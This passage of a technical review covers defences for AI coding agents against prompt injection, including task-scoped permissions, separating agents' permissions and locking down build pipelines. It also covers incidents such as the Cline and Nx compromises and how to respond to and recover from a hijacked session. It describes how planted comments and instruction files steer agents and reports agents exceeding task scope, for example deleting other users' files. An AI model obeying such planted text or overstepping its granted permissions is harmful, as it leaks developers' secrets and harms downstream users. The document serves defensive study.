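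These results show that the mechanism works, but they could hardly have come out otherwise, because the comparison system has no rule for refusing a late request. The tests also supplied the late requests. The benefit to a real developer depends on how often such requests occur:

expected loss avoided = P(session goes wrong) × P(it then uses access that should have ended) × damage

A staged attempt sets both probabilities to one. Santos-Grueiro therefore describes the scripted writes as a check that the protocol behaves as designed, and doesn't offer the live cases as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed. In a test on 14 tasks from real Python projects, all six set-ups, including one with full access, finished every task without a forbidden action, so there was nothing for cancelling access to prevent.

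If the repair session reads the planted comment at the start, the comment is still in the model's context when permission to push arrives, so a compromised agent can wait until then to act. Revoking access helps when the agent completes the sensitive step before it reads untrusted text. For example, an agent investigating a crash could read the production logs, lose access to them, and only then search the web. But anything it had already read in the logs would remain in its context.

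PORTICO also causes some tasks to fail. On 37 tasks, many of which needed access beyond the initial permissions, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for an ordinary sandbox. A version that couldn't grant extra access completed only 21%. In further runs on real projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a system that never cancelled access succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave no way to renew it, and some models didn't request a new grant.

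### Different permissions for different agents

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that divides permission between agents instead of between stages of one agent's work. A main agent assigns parts of a repair to other agents. A runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code, and a verifier runs the tests again.

Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need. It receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, so instructions inside those files can't influence it. Ordinary software then turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. When the main agent creates another agent, it proposes the new agent's permissions, and CapScope removes any that exceed the limit.

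Each capability is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is an effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the target, such as whether a file lies under `src/`. CapScope runs a tool call only if the agent that made it has a capability with the right effect and a test that the target passes. The agents still write ordinary file names instead of presenting unforgeable references, so this is not a capability system in Hardy's strict sense. The result is similar, though, because naming a file no longer gives an agent access to it.

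Suppose the test output contains a false notice telling the agent to replace a signing key in `src/auth/keys.py`. A single policy for the whole task must allow writes under `src/` for the repair, so it also allows the planted change. Under CapScope, the runner that reads the notice can't write to source files with its tools, and the patcher that can write to them hasn't read the notice.

Bouras and colleagues tested five small Python repairs, with malicious instructions in five kinds of text. Each set-up had 75 runs.

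| Limits on the agents | Runs in which the planted action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed rules against familiar dangers | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed rules had almost no effect because the planted actions looked like normal project work. Writing a policy for the task helped somewhat, but dividing the task between agents helped far more. All three remaining failures came through `AGENTS.md`, the instruction file the main agent normally reads. Text that influences the main agent can affect which permissions that agent requests for the others, but it can't raise the overall limit.

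Unlike in PORTICO's late-reuse tests, the model in this experiment decided whether to follow the planted instruction, and under CapScope it tried to in 34 of 75 runs. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens in practice, at least for agents like these. But the experiment used only one model, qwen3.5-flash, and attacks written for the experiment. CapScope would have less to block with a model that resists injection better. Runs with CapScope also took more than twice as long on average as runs without limits, partly because agents kept retrying refused actions.

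For the failing test, PORTICO's approach would withhold permission to push until the tests pass, and CapScope's would withhold it from whichever agent reads the issue comments. A product could do both, but neither approach would examine the code on the branch.

When agents can pass permissions to one another, cancelling access also requires a record of who granted what. Choi and colleagues calculated that a system with *N* agents and *r* kinds of permission needs about *rN* bits of storage if it never cancels anything, and about *rN*² bits in the worst case if it can cancel individual grants. With ten agents and five permissions, that is 50 bits compared with 500, both trivial amounts.

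### When the contract is wrong

PORTICO and CapScope enforce their rules even when the rules are wrong. Santos-Grueiro deliberately introduced errors into the timeout contract. Without the rule for requesting `src/serialization.py`, the agent couldn't do the part of the work that needed the file. When the contract listed the file among the initial permissions, PORTICO made no temporary grant and so had nothing to cancel. When a faulty rule let the agent request the packaging notes, PORTICO allowed the forbidden read.

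Rashidi found that every access-control system in the survey assumes a trustworthy author has written a correct policy, and that none of the papers studies what happens when a hurried author grants too much. Santos-Grueiro reports that eight templates cover all 70 contracts in one audit, so authors might be able to start from a template. But the study didn't measure how long a contract takes to write or whether two people would write the same one.

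CapScope saves the developer this work by having a model draft the policy, but the model makes mistakes too. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the draft omitted the write permission that the patcher needed. A developer could approve missing permissions one at a time, but frequent requests would lead the developer to pay less attention to each one, as happens with ordinary permission prompts.

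In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 infrastructure tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded 143 actions that went beyond what the task allowed. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files in a range of tickets. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so, and the agent's reviewer approves deleting someone else's.

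The products' automated reviewers missed 67% to 92% of those 132 actions. After the researchers added one sentence defining the scope of each request, the reviewers missed 8% to 26% and also blocked less legitimate work. Moving to a stronger model from the same company didn't reliably help, which makes sense if the reviewers had lacked the rule itself. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

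The researchers derived those sentences from the answer key, so they were all correct. A real developer has no answer key and may not think of a rule until the agent breaks it. The researchers didn't test incomplete or mistaken statements, which are probably what a busy developer would write. Developers may do better by naming the target in the request. When the request named the target, the agents went too far in 0% to 3% of cases, compared with 31% to 75% for the vaguest requests.

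### Actions the monitor misses or misunderstands

A monitor can block only the actions that reach it. PORTICO's guarantees don't cover shell commands, network connections or file access that bypass it, and CapScope's checks apply to tool calls, so both need a sandbox underneath. Commey's broker needed one too, since attacks that bypassed it succeeded.

Even if a monitor receives every request, a write can happen after its grant has ended. This happens if the grant ends between PORTICO's approval and the write. The test system avoided this by handling one request at a time. A product that handles several at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect.

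Shell commands are the hardest case, because the monitor has to work out from a line of text which files and services the command will affect. PORTICO extracts file names, network destinations and git operations where it can, and refuses unfamiliar commands or sends them for approval. Santos-Grueiro checked this only on the commands that appeared in the tests. CapScope splits a compound command into parts and checks each one, so permission to run `pytest`, a Python test runner, doesn't extend to another command on the same line.

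That check doesn't cover the project code that `pytest` runs. In the signing-key example, CapScope would stop the runner from editing the key with its file tools, but a malicious test could still change it. Bouras and colleagues rely on a sandbox to prevent this. They also let agents use search commands such as `grep` without checking which folders these read, so CapScope's limits on reading don't keep files secret.

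A narrower sandbox for each agent would close some of these gaps. If the operating system made `src/` read-only for the runner's commands, neither the agent nor the test could change the key there. The harness would need to turn each agent's capabilities into sandbox rules, much as Commey's broker does for the programs it starts.

### Do these systems work better than isolation?

Rashidi surveyed 39 papers in July 2026, including five on isolation and six on access control. None of these 11 papers tested its system against one from the other group on a shared benchmark. A company therefore couldn't tell whether a sandbox or a system like PORTICO would stop more of the same attacks, or how much it would gain by using both. Rashidi also found no tests of access control on the unrequested actions that Qu and colleagues had recorded. The search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed some comparisons.

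The PORTICO paper includes a partial comparison with a simple sandbox. In 17 scenarios with forbidden resources within reach, the sandbox allowed a violation in 86% of runs, while PORTICO allowed none in 85 runs. But Santos-Grueiro built the sandbox as a baseline and did not give it the contract that PORTICO enforced. Because that contract also defined what counted as a violation, the sandbox was bound to do worse.

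Later work, including the 74-attack comparison by Commey, has narrowed the gap. *Permission Denied* (2026) added several levels of operating-system restrictions to an existing coding benchmark, but measured how much the restrictions affected the agents' success and costs, not how many attacks they stopped.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured both harm and lost work in two rounds, one of 110 runs and one of 300. Attacks caused no observed harm in a strict sandbox, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one round and 12 of 24 in the other, because some required uploading a report. When a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent, the uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to the report. Checking the contents for known secrets still let the agent complete all the harmless tasks, though two attacks in the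 larger round got a secret through.

Singh and Srinivasa used one model and tasks they wrote themselves, and they don't claim that any of the defences resists attacks in general. No one seems to have compared a published isolation system with PORTICO or CapScope using attacks that neither system's developers wrote. Such a comparison would also have to measure the time people spend writing contracts, which none of these studies did.

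## Containing agents in automated build runners

When the agent pushes its fix, GitHub may start a build job that holds credentials the agent's session never had. That job runs on another machine, so the sandbox on the laptop doesn't restrict it. Some projects also run an agent inside a build job, where it reads text that any GitHub user can write.

### A build job from trigger to publication

GitHub's build system is called GitHub Actions. A project describes its jobs in workflow files, which it keeps in the repository. A job that publishes a package goes through these steps:

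1. An event, such as a push, a new issue or a scheduled time, matches a trigger in a workflow file.
2. GitHub assigns a runner and creates a job token, which works only for that repository. The job also receives any stored secrets that its workflow file names.
3. The runner downloads the project's code. It may also restore a cache, a set of files that an earlier job saved to spare later jobs the work of fetching or building them.
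4. The runner executes the job's commands, including tests and packages that strangers wrote.
5. The job writes its results. It can add to the log and the cache, change the repository if its token permits, and upload a package to a registry such as npm.
6. The job token expires, and GitHub deletes the runner if it is a disposable virtual machine. The log, the cache and the published package remain.

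A job's trigger largely determines whose text or code the job handles and which credentials it has. In the table, a fork is an outsider's own copy of the repository, and the main branch is the project's official version of the code.

| Trigger | Who can start the job | What it processes | Credentials | Can it write to the main branch's cache? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone, in a public repository | The outsider's code | Read-only token, no secrets | No, it has a separate cache |
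| `pull_request_target` | Anyone, in a public repository | The project's own workflow, the outsider's text and sometimes the outsider's code | Job token and secrets | Not since June 2026 |
| New issue or comment | Anyone, in a public repository | The project's own workflow and the outsider's text | Job token and secrets | Not since June 2026 |
| Push or schedule | People with write access, or the clock | Code in the repository | Job token and secrets | Yes, when it runs on the main branch |
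| Manual start | People or programs with write access | Code on the chosen branch | Job token and secrets | Yes, when it runs on the main branch |

The `pull_request_target` trigger exists because some checks on outsiders' work need credentials, for example to reach a private package registry. It becomes dangerous when the job downloads the outsider's code and runs it.

According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, the job token's short life gives little protection because an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second. GitHub automatically removes secrets from logs, but warns that this isn't a true security boundary because code in the job can disguise a secret before printing it.

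Companies can supply their own runners and use each one for many jobs. These runners are often inside the company's network and may keep credentials from earlier jobs. Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises against using them with public repositories, because anyone who opens a pull request might run code on the machine and keep access to it.

### How a runner differs from a laptop

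A runner is easier to contain than a laptop in one respect. It has no developer's home folder, so a forgotten SSH key or an old cloud login can't be on the runner unless someone put it there. Maintainers can read the project's workflow files and list nearly everything each job receives.

Nobody watches a runner while it works, so no developer is there to interrupt the agent as they would on a laptop. Strangers also have more control over when an attack happens. A comment planted for a laptop agent does nothing until a developer starts a task that leads the agent to it. On a runner, opening an issue can both start the job and give the agent the stranger's text, and the stranger can open another issue if the first one fails.

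A publishing job can also harm people outside the company. Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, is installed about six million times a week. At that rate, a malicious version could be installed roughly 140,000 times in four hours if everyone took the newest version. Many projects pin the version they use, so the real number would be lower.

### An agent that labels new issues

Before agents, the text of an issue could harm a build job only if a script carelessly placed it inside a command. An agent has to read that text to do its job, so the project can't keep a stranger's words away from the agent.

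Suppose the company in the running example maintains a public package, and an agent reads each new issue and labels it as a bug, a question or something else. The agent needs the issue's text and the list of labels. It doesn't need a shell. A stranger then opens an issue containing instructions that the agent follows. The damage depends on what the job holds:

| What the job holds | What a compromised agent could do |
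|---|---|
| Read-only token for the public repository | Propose wrong labels; waste the project's model budget; reveal any other secret in the job if it has a way to send data out |
| Token that can write to issues | Mislabel, rewrite or close issues; post spam or stolen data in comments |
| Token that can write to the whole repository | Change code on unprotected branches; alter releases; start other jobs that hold more secrets |
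| Publishing token | Release a tampered package to everyone who installs it |

A read-only token is nearly harmless here because the repository is already public. That changes if the credential also covers private repositories. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* summarises a case that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026 and named GitLost. A public issue steered an agent that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. An ordinary job token wouldn't have allowed this because it covers only one repository.

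Restricting the form of the agent's output also limits how much it can leak. An agent that can write comments could leak a 240-bit Amazon key in a single comment. If it can only pick one of 16 labels, it can leak at most four bits per issue, so leaking the whole key would take at least 60 issues.

### The Cline compromise

Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran almost exactly this kind of job. Its *Post-mortem* explains that in December 2025 the company set up Claude to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Its token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code or publish anything.

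The issue job shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held Cline's publishing credentials. Code running in the issue job could replace saved files that the release job would later restore and run. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published the flaw on 9 February, then removed the agent's workflows within 30 minutes. But one exposed npm token stayed active, and on 17 February someone used it to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool.

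For about eight hours, installing that version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users hadn't asked for. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found no other change except the version number. The person who published it could have included far more harmful code.

Nothing separated the cache of a job that strangers could influence from the cache of a job that could publish. The limited token didn't prevent the attack because a job could write to the cache without permission to change the repository. The disposable runner didn't prevent it either, because the cache outlived the runner. Removing the agent's access to a shell would have made the attack much harder, and the agent didn't need a shell for labelling. Cline now compares its old setup to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

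### The Nx compromise

The attack on Nx in August 2025 began without an agent, through a job that checked pull request titles. Strumpflohner, writing for the company in *S1ngularity*, reports that the job put each title into a shell command without sanitizing it, so an outsider could run code by including it in a title. The job used `pull_request_target`, and its token could write to the whole repository. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023, but older repositories such as Nx's kept the previous setting.

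The attackers used the token to run the publishing job with their own script, which took the stored npm token. Anyone who got into the repository could release a package, which Strumpflohner calls the company's one critical mistake.

The malicious versions were available for four hours. On each machine that installed them, a script collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. It also looked for installed coding agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and ran them with their permission checks switched off, prompting them to search for files likely to contain secrets. The script then uploaded the data to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

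More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed this way. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined data from over a thousand of these cases and found that about half the victims had at least one of the three agents. Claude refused the request almost a quarter of the time. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini also failed, because its default settings confined it to the project folder.

The agents helped to steal files in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files in Wiz's sample held fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. Ordinary code that read well-known locations took most of them. Today's agents would probably search more skilfully, but might refuse more often.

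On the victims' machines, nothing separated a package's installation script from the rest of the user's account. Attackers later used leaked GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, across at least 480 accounts.

Nx's genuine packages carried a signed record of the build job that made them. The malicious packages had no such record, which helped the company recognise them but didn't prevent people from installing them, because npm didn't require one.

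### How a build system amplifies an agent's privileges

In both attacks, a job with modest permissions led to a job with much greater ones. Goel's analysis of build systems as amplifiers generalises this. An agent's own credentials understate its reach if it can start or influence other jobs:

effective reach = what its own credentials permit ∪ what the jobs it can start or alter permit

GitHub withholds secrets from a pull request that comes from a fork, but the agent in the laptop repair session pushes its branch to the company's own repository. GitHub therefore treats the work as an insider's, and the resulting job can receive secrets. A compromised session can exploit this without changing a workflow file, by putting harmful code in the test that the job runs.

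After testing an agent without defences, Goel ran each of the four scenarios ten more times with a defence chosen for it.

| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Tasks completed, without and with | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job that needs only file tools | A list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 and 6 | 36 seconds longer |
| Instructions planted in repository files | A filter on what the agent reads | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 and 10 | 3,219 seconds longer |
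| Secrets in environment variables | Removing the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 | 23 seconds longer |
| Pipeline scripts that send secrets out | A policy check on the scripts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 | 208 seconds shorter |

The filter failed half the time. It had to recognise malicious text among files the agent needed for its work, which removing the secrets didn't require. In the last three scenarios, the agent finished its task in every unprotected run but leaked secrets in nearly all of them, so a company can't tell from a successful build whether the job leaked secrets.

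Goel presents the experiment as an illustration, and it can't support much more, since each defence targeted a known problem. Ten clean runs are also weak evidence of safety, because a defence that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing ten in a row. The experiment also didn't compare the same agent with and without access to a build system. The case for amplification rests mainly on the reasoning and on incidents such as Cline and Nx.

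### Separating the agent from permission to write

GitHub has its own system for running agents in build jobs, called Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. For the labelling agent, the design in GitHub's *Security Architecture* works roughly like this:

1. The project describes the task, and a compiler turns the description into a workflow with fixed permissions and network rules.
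2. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. The key for the model stays in a separate proxy.
3. The agent writes its proposal, such as adding the label "bug" to one issue, to a file. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
4. After the agent has stopped, a separate job with no write permission examines the proposal for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection.
5. Ordinary software checks that the project allows this kind of change, enforces a limit on the number of changes, and removes unwanted links and secrets.
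6. Another job, which can write to issues, applies the label.

GitHub's permission to write to issues covers labels, comments and new issues, so a token alone can't restrict an agent to labelling. The last job enforces that restriction by performing only the operations that the project has listed. If a stranger takes over the agent, the likely result is a wrong label.

The same arrangement suits an agent that repairs code and proposes its changes as pull requests. The project might allow three pull requests per run. By default, the system also ignores pull requests from forks, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*.

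Examining the proposal is less dependable than separating permissions. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the examination uses the same AI engine as the agent unless the project chooses another. An attacker who has misled the agent may be able to mislead the examiner through the agent's output. Projects can add conventional scanners, and if the examination fails to run, the workflow stops without writing anything. Jha and colleagues found that most defences in their survey of coding-agent security rely on a model's judgement. Here, the limit on writing still holds when the model misjudges a proposal.

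Keeping secrets away from the agent made the system harder to build, because coding agents rely on compilers and other tools on the machine. GitHub therefore shows the agent some parts of the runner's file system and hides others. GitHub also warns that the model proxy doesn't authenticate individual programs in the agent's container, so hostile code there might use the model even though it can't read the key. A project can also undo much of the protection by supplying an overly broad credential, as GitLost showed. *Under the hood* reports no tests of how many attacks the design stops. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which sets out the rules for the writing stage, was still a working draft in October.

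### Separating outsiders' jobs from publishing jobs

Many projects run agents in ordinary GitHub Actions, without this system. In June 2026 GitHub made two changes to its defaults that help these projects. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs that outsiders can start may still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This should block the route that Cline described. Pushes and scheduled jobs can still write to the cache, so a malicious package that runs in one of them could still affect a later release. Cline has stopped using caches in every job that handles publishing credentials. Those jobs will take longer, but most projects publish far less often than they test.

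GitHub (2026) also changed the standard tool that jobs use to download a repository. The tool no longer downloads an outsider's code in the most common unsafe uses of `pull_request_target`, and GitHub extended this check to older versions in July. Projects set to use an exact version must upgrade manually to get it. The check doesn't cover code that a job downloads in other ways or jobs triggered by a comment, and a project can switch it off.

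Publishing rights need their own protection. Nx and Cline both kept an npm token as a stored secret, which a thief could use from anywhere. Both have replaced it with short-lived identity tokens, so neither project has a permanent npm token to steal. Datadog Security Labs explains that when a publishing job runs, the build system issues a signed token identifying the workflow, and npm checks it against the package's settings.

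Malicious code that gets into the publishing job can still publish packages. In May 2026 attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a poisoned cache, an unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow and a token taken from a running job. Identity tokens make it more important to control what the publishing job restores and runs.

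Protected branches help with that. A project can require a colleague's review before anything enters the main branch, and can put its publishing credentials in an environment, a named group of secrets with rules about which jobs receive them. If only jobs on the main branch qualify, a script on another branch doesn't receive the credentials. That combination would probably have stopped the attackers from taking Nx's npm token. But the rule has to check the right branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) moved the check for `pull_request_target` jobs to the project's default branch, so that it relies on a trusted version.

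Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. Permission prompts on a laptop are so frequent that approving them becomes routine, but a project may publish only a few times a week, so the approver has more reason to check each release. The approver still can't see a malicious change hidden deep in a package that the project depends on, but the approval step would delay an attack like the one on TanStack, which otherwise finishes before anyone has read the first alert.

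### Stolen developer credentials in autumn 2026

Most of these measures keep outsiders away from privileged jobs. They do less against someone who has a developer's token, because GitHub treats that person as a member of the project.

The security company Wiz began tracking a campaign called Gheist in September 2026. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The attackers' software used each stolen token to add a workflow to every repository it could reach. The workflow was meant to print the repository's secrets in its log, which the software then downloaded. According to IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026), GitHub's log filter missed the secrets because it looks for their exact text and the workflow had encoded them. The data left through GitHub, so egress rules on the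 runner had no unusual traffic to block.

Since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until someone approves them, which blocked the attack there. The attack succeeded in some private repositories and company accounts. IntelFusions describes one pattern in which someone used cloud credentials from the same organisation a few hours later to list the contents of its secret store.

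The token on the example laptop would be valuable to such attackers. GitHub doesn't show developers a secret after it is saved, but anyone with a token that can add a workflow can start a job that receives the stored secrets. If the laptop's token allows this in all 40 repositories, a thief could get the secrets from every one, including production credentials that the developer has never seen. Attackers could not have planted a new workflow using a token that was limited to one repository and lacked permission to change workflow files.

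Other campaigns were similar. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) describes one in October that took build secrets and searched source code and its history for cloud and AI credentials. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) links the Gheist and Testmetest campaigns to stolen developer credentials and lists the settings of AI coding assistants among the places security teams overlook.

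In November, attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the secret-stealing code ran in more than 1,800 of them, or about 3%. Limits on outsiders' pull requests probably stopped it from running in many of the others, though some may have had no build jobs to attack.

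None of these campaigns needed a coding agent, but an agent that leaks its developer's GitHub token would give attackers the same starting point. The company's private repositories wouldn't have the approval hold that protected public ones from Gheist. The company can add a similar barrier by requiring a person to approve any job before it receives production or publishing secrets.

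## Stopping a compromised session and undoing its effects

Closing a coding agent after an attacker has taken over its session doesn't undo what the attacker has already done. The attacker may have copied credentials, planted a file that a later session will read, or deleted data, and each of these needs a separate remedy.

| Action | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | The agent and the programs it started can do nothing more on that machine | Copied credentials, which still work elsewhere |
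| Revoke the credentials | Services refuse them, whoever presents them | Files, accounts and new keys that the session created |
| Remove what the session left behind | Later sessions don't read the attacker's instructions or run the attacker's code | Deleted and altered data |
| Reverse what the session changed | Files and records return to an earlier state | Copies of data that other people now hold |

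Suppose a planted comment takes over the repair session at 9:00, and the session immediately sends all four of the laptop's credentials to a stranger. The agent also repairs the test, so the developer notices nothing and closes the session at 9:10. At 15:00 the cloud provider warns the company that someone has used the developer's login from an unfamiliar address. The attack is still going on almost six hours after the session ended.

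### The order of response

The company should probably work in this order:

1. Disconnect the laptop from the network and stop any program the session left running. This takes seconds and doesn't require anyone to know what happened. If the agent ran in a virtual machine, pausing it also preserves its memory for investigators.
2. Revoke all four credentials from another machine. The cloud login comes first, because it reaches production and may be able to create more credentials. The publishing token comes next, because a tampered package harms people outside the company.
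3. Search the services' logs for anything those credentials created, such as a cloud key, a deploy key or a GitHub workflow, and disable it. One new key may have created another, so the search has to continue until it finds nothing new.
4. Copy the logs and the laptop's disk, since cleaning the laptop destroys evidence.
5. Remove planted files and settings, or rebuild the laptop from scratch.
6. Issue new credentials and put them only on a clean machine.
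7. Restore damaged data.

The company should issue new credentials and restore data last, because an attacker who still has access can steal the new credentials and delete the data again. If production is down, the company may have to bring it back sooner, but only after shutting the attacker out of production. If nobody can get to the laptop quickly, the company should revoke the existing credentials without waiting for it.

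Rotating a credential (replacing it with a new one) doesn't always revoke the old one. Many services let the old and new keys work at the same time so that a company can switch without an outage. During an attack, that overlap gives the thief more time to use the stolen key.

### How long a stolen credential works

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or until revocation takes effect, whichever comes first:

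exposure = min(time of expiry, time of effective revocation) − time of theft

A thief who steals a 90-day GitHub token can use it for 6.5 hours if the company detects the theft after 6 hours and revokes the token 30 minutes later. If the token lasts one hour and the session can't renew it, the thief can use it for at most one hour, even if nobody detects the theft.

Detection takes six of the 6.5 hours. Revoking the token in 15 minutes instead of 30 would shorten the exposure by only 4%, but detecting the theft in three hours instead of six would shorten it by almost half.

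Revoking a credential takes effect only when services stop accepting it. Some services verify a signed token without contacting the issuer, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. An ordinary SSH key has no expiry date, so someone has to remove its public half from every machine that accepts it. An attacker with the key can still log in to any machine that was missed. Trying the old credential after revoking it is a quick way to check whether a service still accepts it.

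The formula covers one credential, while a thief may hold several. The attack continues until the last of them stops working:

end of access = the latest, over every credential the attacker holds, of min(its expiry, its effective revocation)

This includes credentials that the attacker obtained by using the first one.

| What the thief has | What the company does | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|
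| A one-hour token | Nothing | At most 1 hour |
| The same token and a refresh token that lasts six months | Revokes both after 6.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| The same two tokens | Revokes only the one-hour token | Up to six months, and longer if each renewal supplies a new refresh token |
| A one-hour token that the thief used to create a permanent key | Finds and revokes the key after 12 days | 12 days |

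The company may not know which credentials the thief copied, because reading a file often leaves no record. It therefore has to revoke every credential the session could read, including those that don't appear in any suspicious log entry.

### An incomplete rotation at Aqua Security

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known flaws. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers got back into the project after Aqua thought it had shut them out. In late February 2026 they exploited a misconfigured build system and took a privileged token. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the incident and rotated its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.

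On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub build component to code that stole credentials, so projects began running that code without changing anything. The component then ran the real scan, so its users saw the output they expected. Three days later, the attackers published two more malicious versions through Docker Hub, a registry for container images, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

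GitHub's security advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) says that the credential rotation "was not atomic", meaning that the team didn't revoke all the credentials at the same time. The rotation took a few days, and the advisory suggests, but doesn't establish, that during this time the attackers used a token that still worked to read the new secrets.

The order of rotation matters when one credential gives access to another. Suppose token A can read the store that holds token B. If the company replaces B on Monday but doesn't revoke A until Wednesday, a thief with A can take the new B on Tuesday. Revoking both before creating replacements prevents this, but it stops builds and releases until the replacements are in place, which is presumably why companies prefer to replace credentials one by one.

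According to GitHub's advisory, the attackers published the Docker Hub releases with a separately stolen Docker Hub login, so revoking every GitHub credential would not have been enough to stop them.

The two accounts also imply different times for the end of the 19 March attack. Aqua Security writes that the team contained it at about 20:38 UTC, three hours after it began. The advisory lists the build component as exposed for roughly 12 hours, until about 05:40 the next morning. A company that ran the component overnight and relied on the earlier time could have wrongly concluded that its secrets were safe.

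Aqua later revoked tokens and locked down service accounts across its open-source organisation, and it is reducing its use of long-lived tokens. On developers' machines, the malicious version of Trivy also installed a background program that could fetch and run more code. Updating Trivy didn't remove that program, so Aqua told users to look for it and delete it.

### What outlives a session

Coding agents give an attacker more places to leave instructions that persist after a session ends. Anthropic lists product memory, `CLAUDE.md` instruction files, mounted folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. If an attacker plants an instruction in any of these, the agent loads it again each time it starts, even if the user has cleared the conversation.

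| What remains | How it takes effect later | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` | The next agent started in that folder follows it | Restore the reviewed version; delete copies in folders that shouldn't have one |
| The agent's memory | The harness adds it to later sessions, perhaps in other projects | Delete entries written since the takeover |
| Tool-server settings and hooks | The harness starts a program or runs a command in later sessions | Restore the settings from a clean copy, including those in the home folder |
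| Planted code | It runs when someone tests, builds or releases the project | Review every change since the takeover, on every branch |

The security company Tenable found that variants of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that targets package registries, attack these settings. Besides stealing tokens, the worm searches the developer's home folder for coding assistants' configuration files and adds a hook to each one it finds, so that the malware runs every time the developer starts a session. If the developer's company issued new tokens without cleaning those files, the malware could steal the new tokens in the next session.

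Instruction files are harder to check because they contain ordinary language. Google Cloud points out that a file can be dangerous without containing any exploit code. A scanner that looks for malicious programs may therefore find nothing. Google Cloud also notes that reusing instruction files across repositories can spread malicious instructions. NVIDIA recommends protecting `AGENTS.md` with endpoint security tools and monitoring it for unexpected changes. This works better for a file the company already knows about than for a new one in a folder where nobody expected an agent to run.

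### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

*Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by the company Forever Security in October 2026, reports a case of this kind from a customer's machine. According to the company, its software stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package before any of the package's code ran. The agent was following an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder that looked like engineering notes. The file led the agent to rewrite its own configuration, which could let an attacker run code on the machine or steal the agent's login token.

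Nobody at the customer knew where the file had come from. Forever's explanation is that a website can save a file in Downloads without the user's approval, and an agent started there treats the file as the user's own instructions. Its researchers reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, using the real malicious package in the Codex test. They showed that a website could have delivered the customer's file, but did not establish that this happened.

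Forever estimates that about half its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. But elsewhere in the post, it says half of the companies it measured had any employees using such assistants, a different claim that would make the first one surprising. Forever also sells protection against this attack.

A harness could ignore instruction files in Downloads, or show a new one to the user before loading it. Showing the file would help only if the user read it, and any permission prompt has the same weakness. Still, the post seems too pessimistic in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, on the grounds that their agents are supposed to follow the `AGENTS.md` in a folder.

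Deleting the planted file isn't enough if the agent has already changed its configuration. Searching for every change takes time and can miss something, so rebuilding the environment is often safer. The container in which claude.ai runs code keeps its files only for the session, so Anthropic doesn't have to clean it afterwards. Files in a laptop's home folder persist after the session, and restoring the folder from a backup helps only if the backup was made before the takeover, since a later one may contain the same planted file.

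### Logs the agent can't alter

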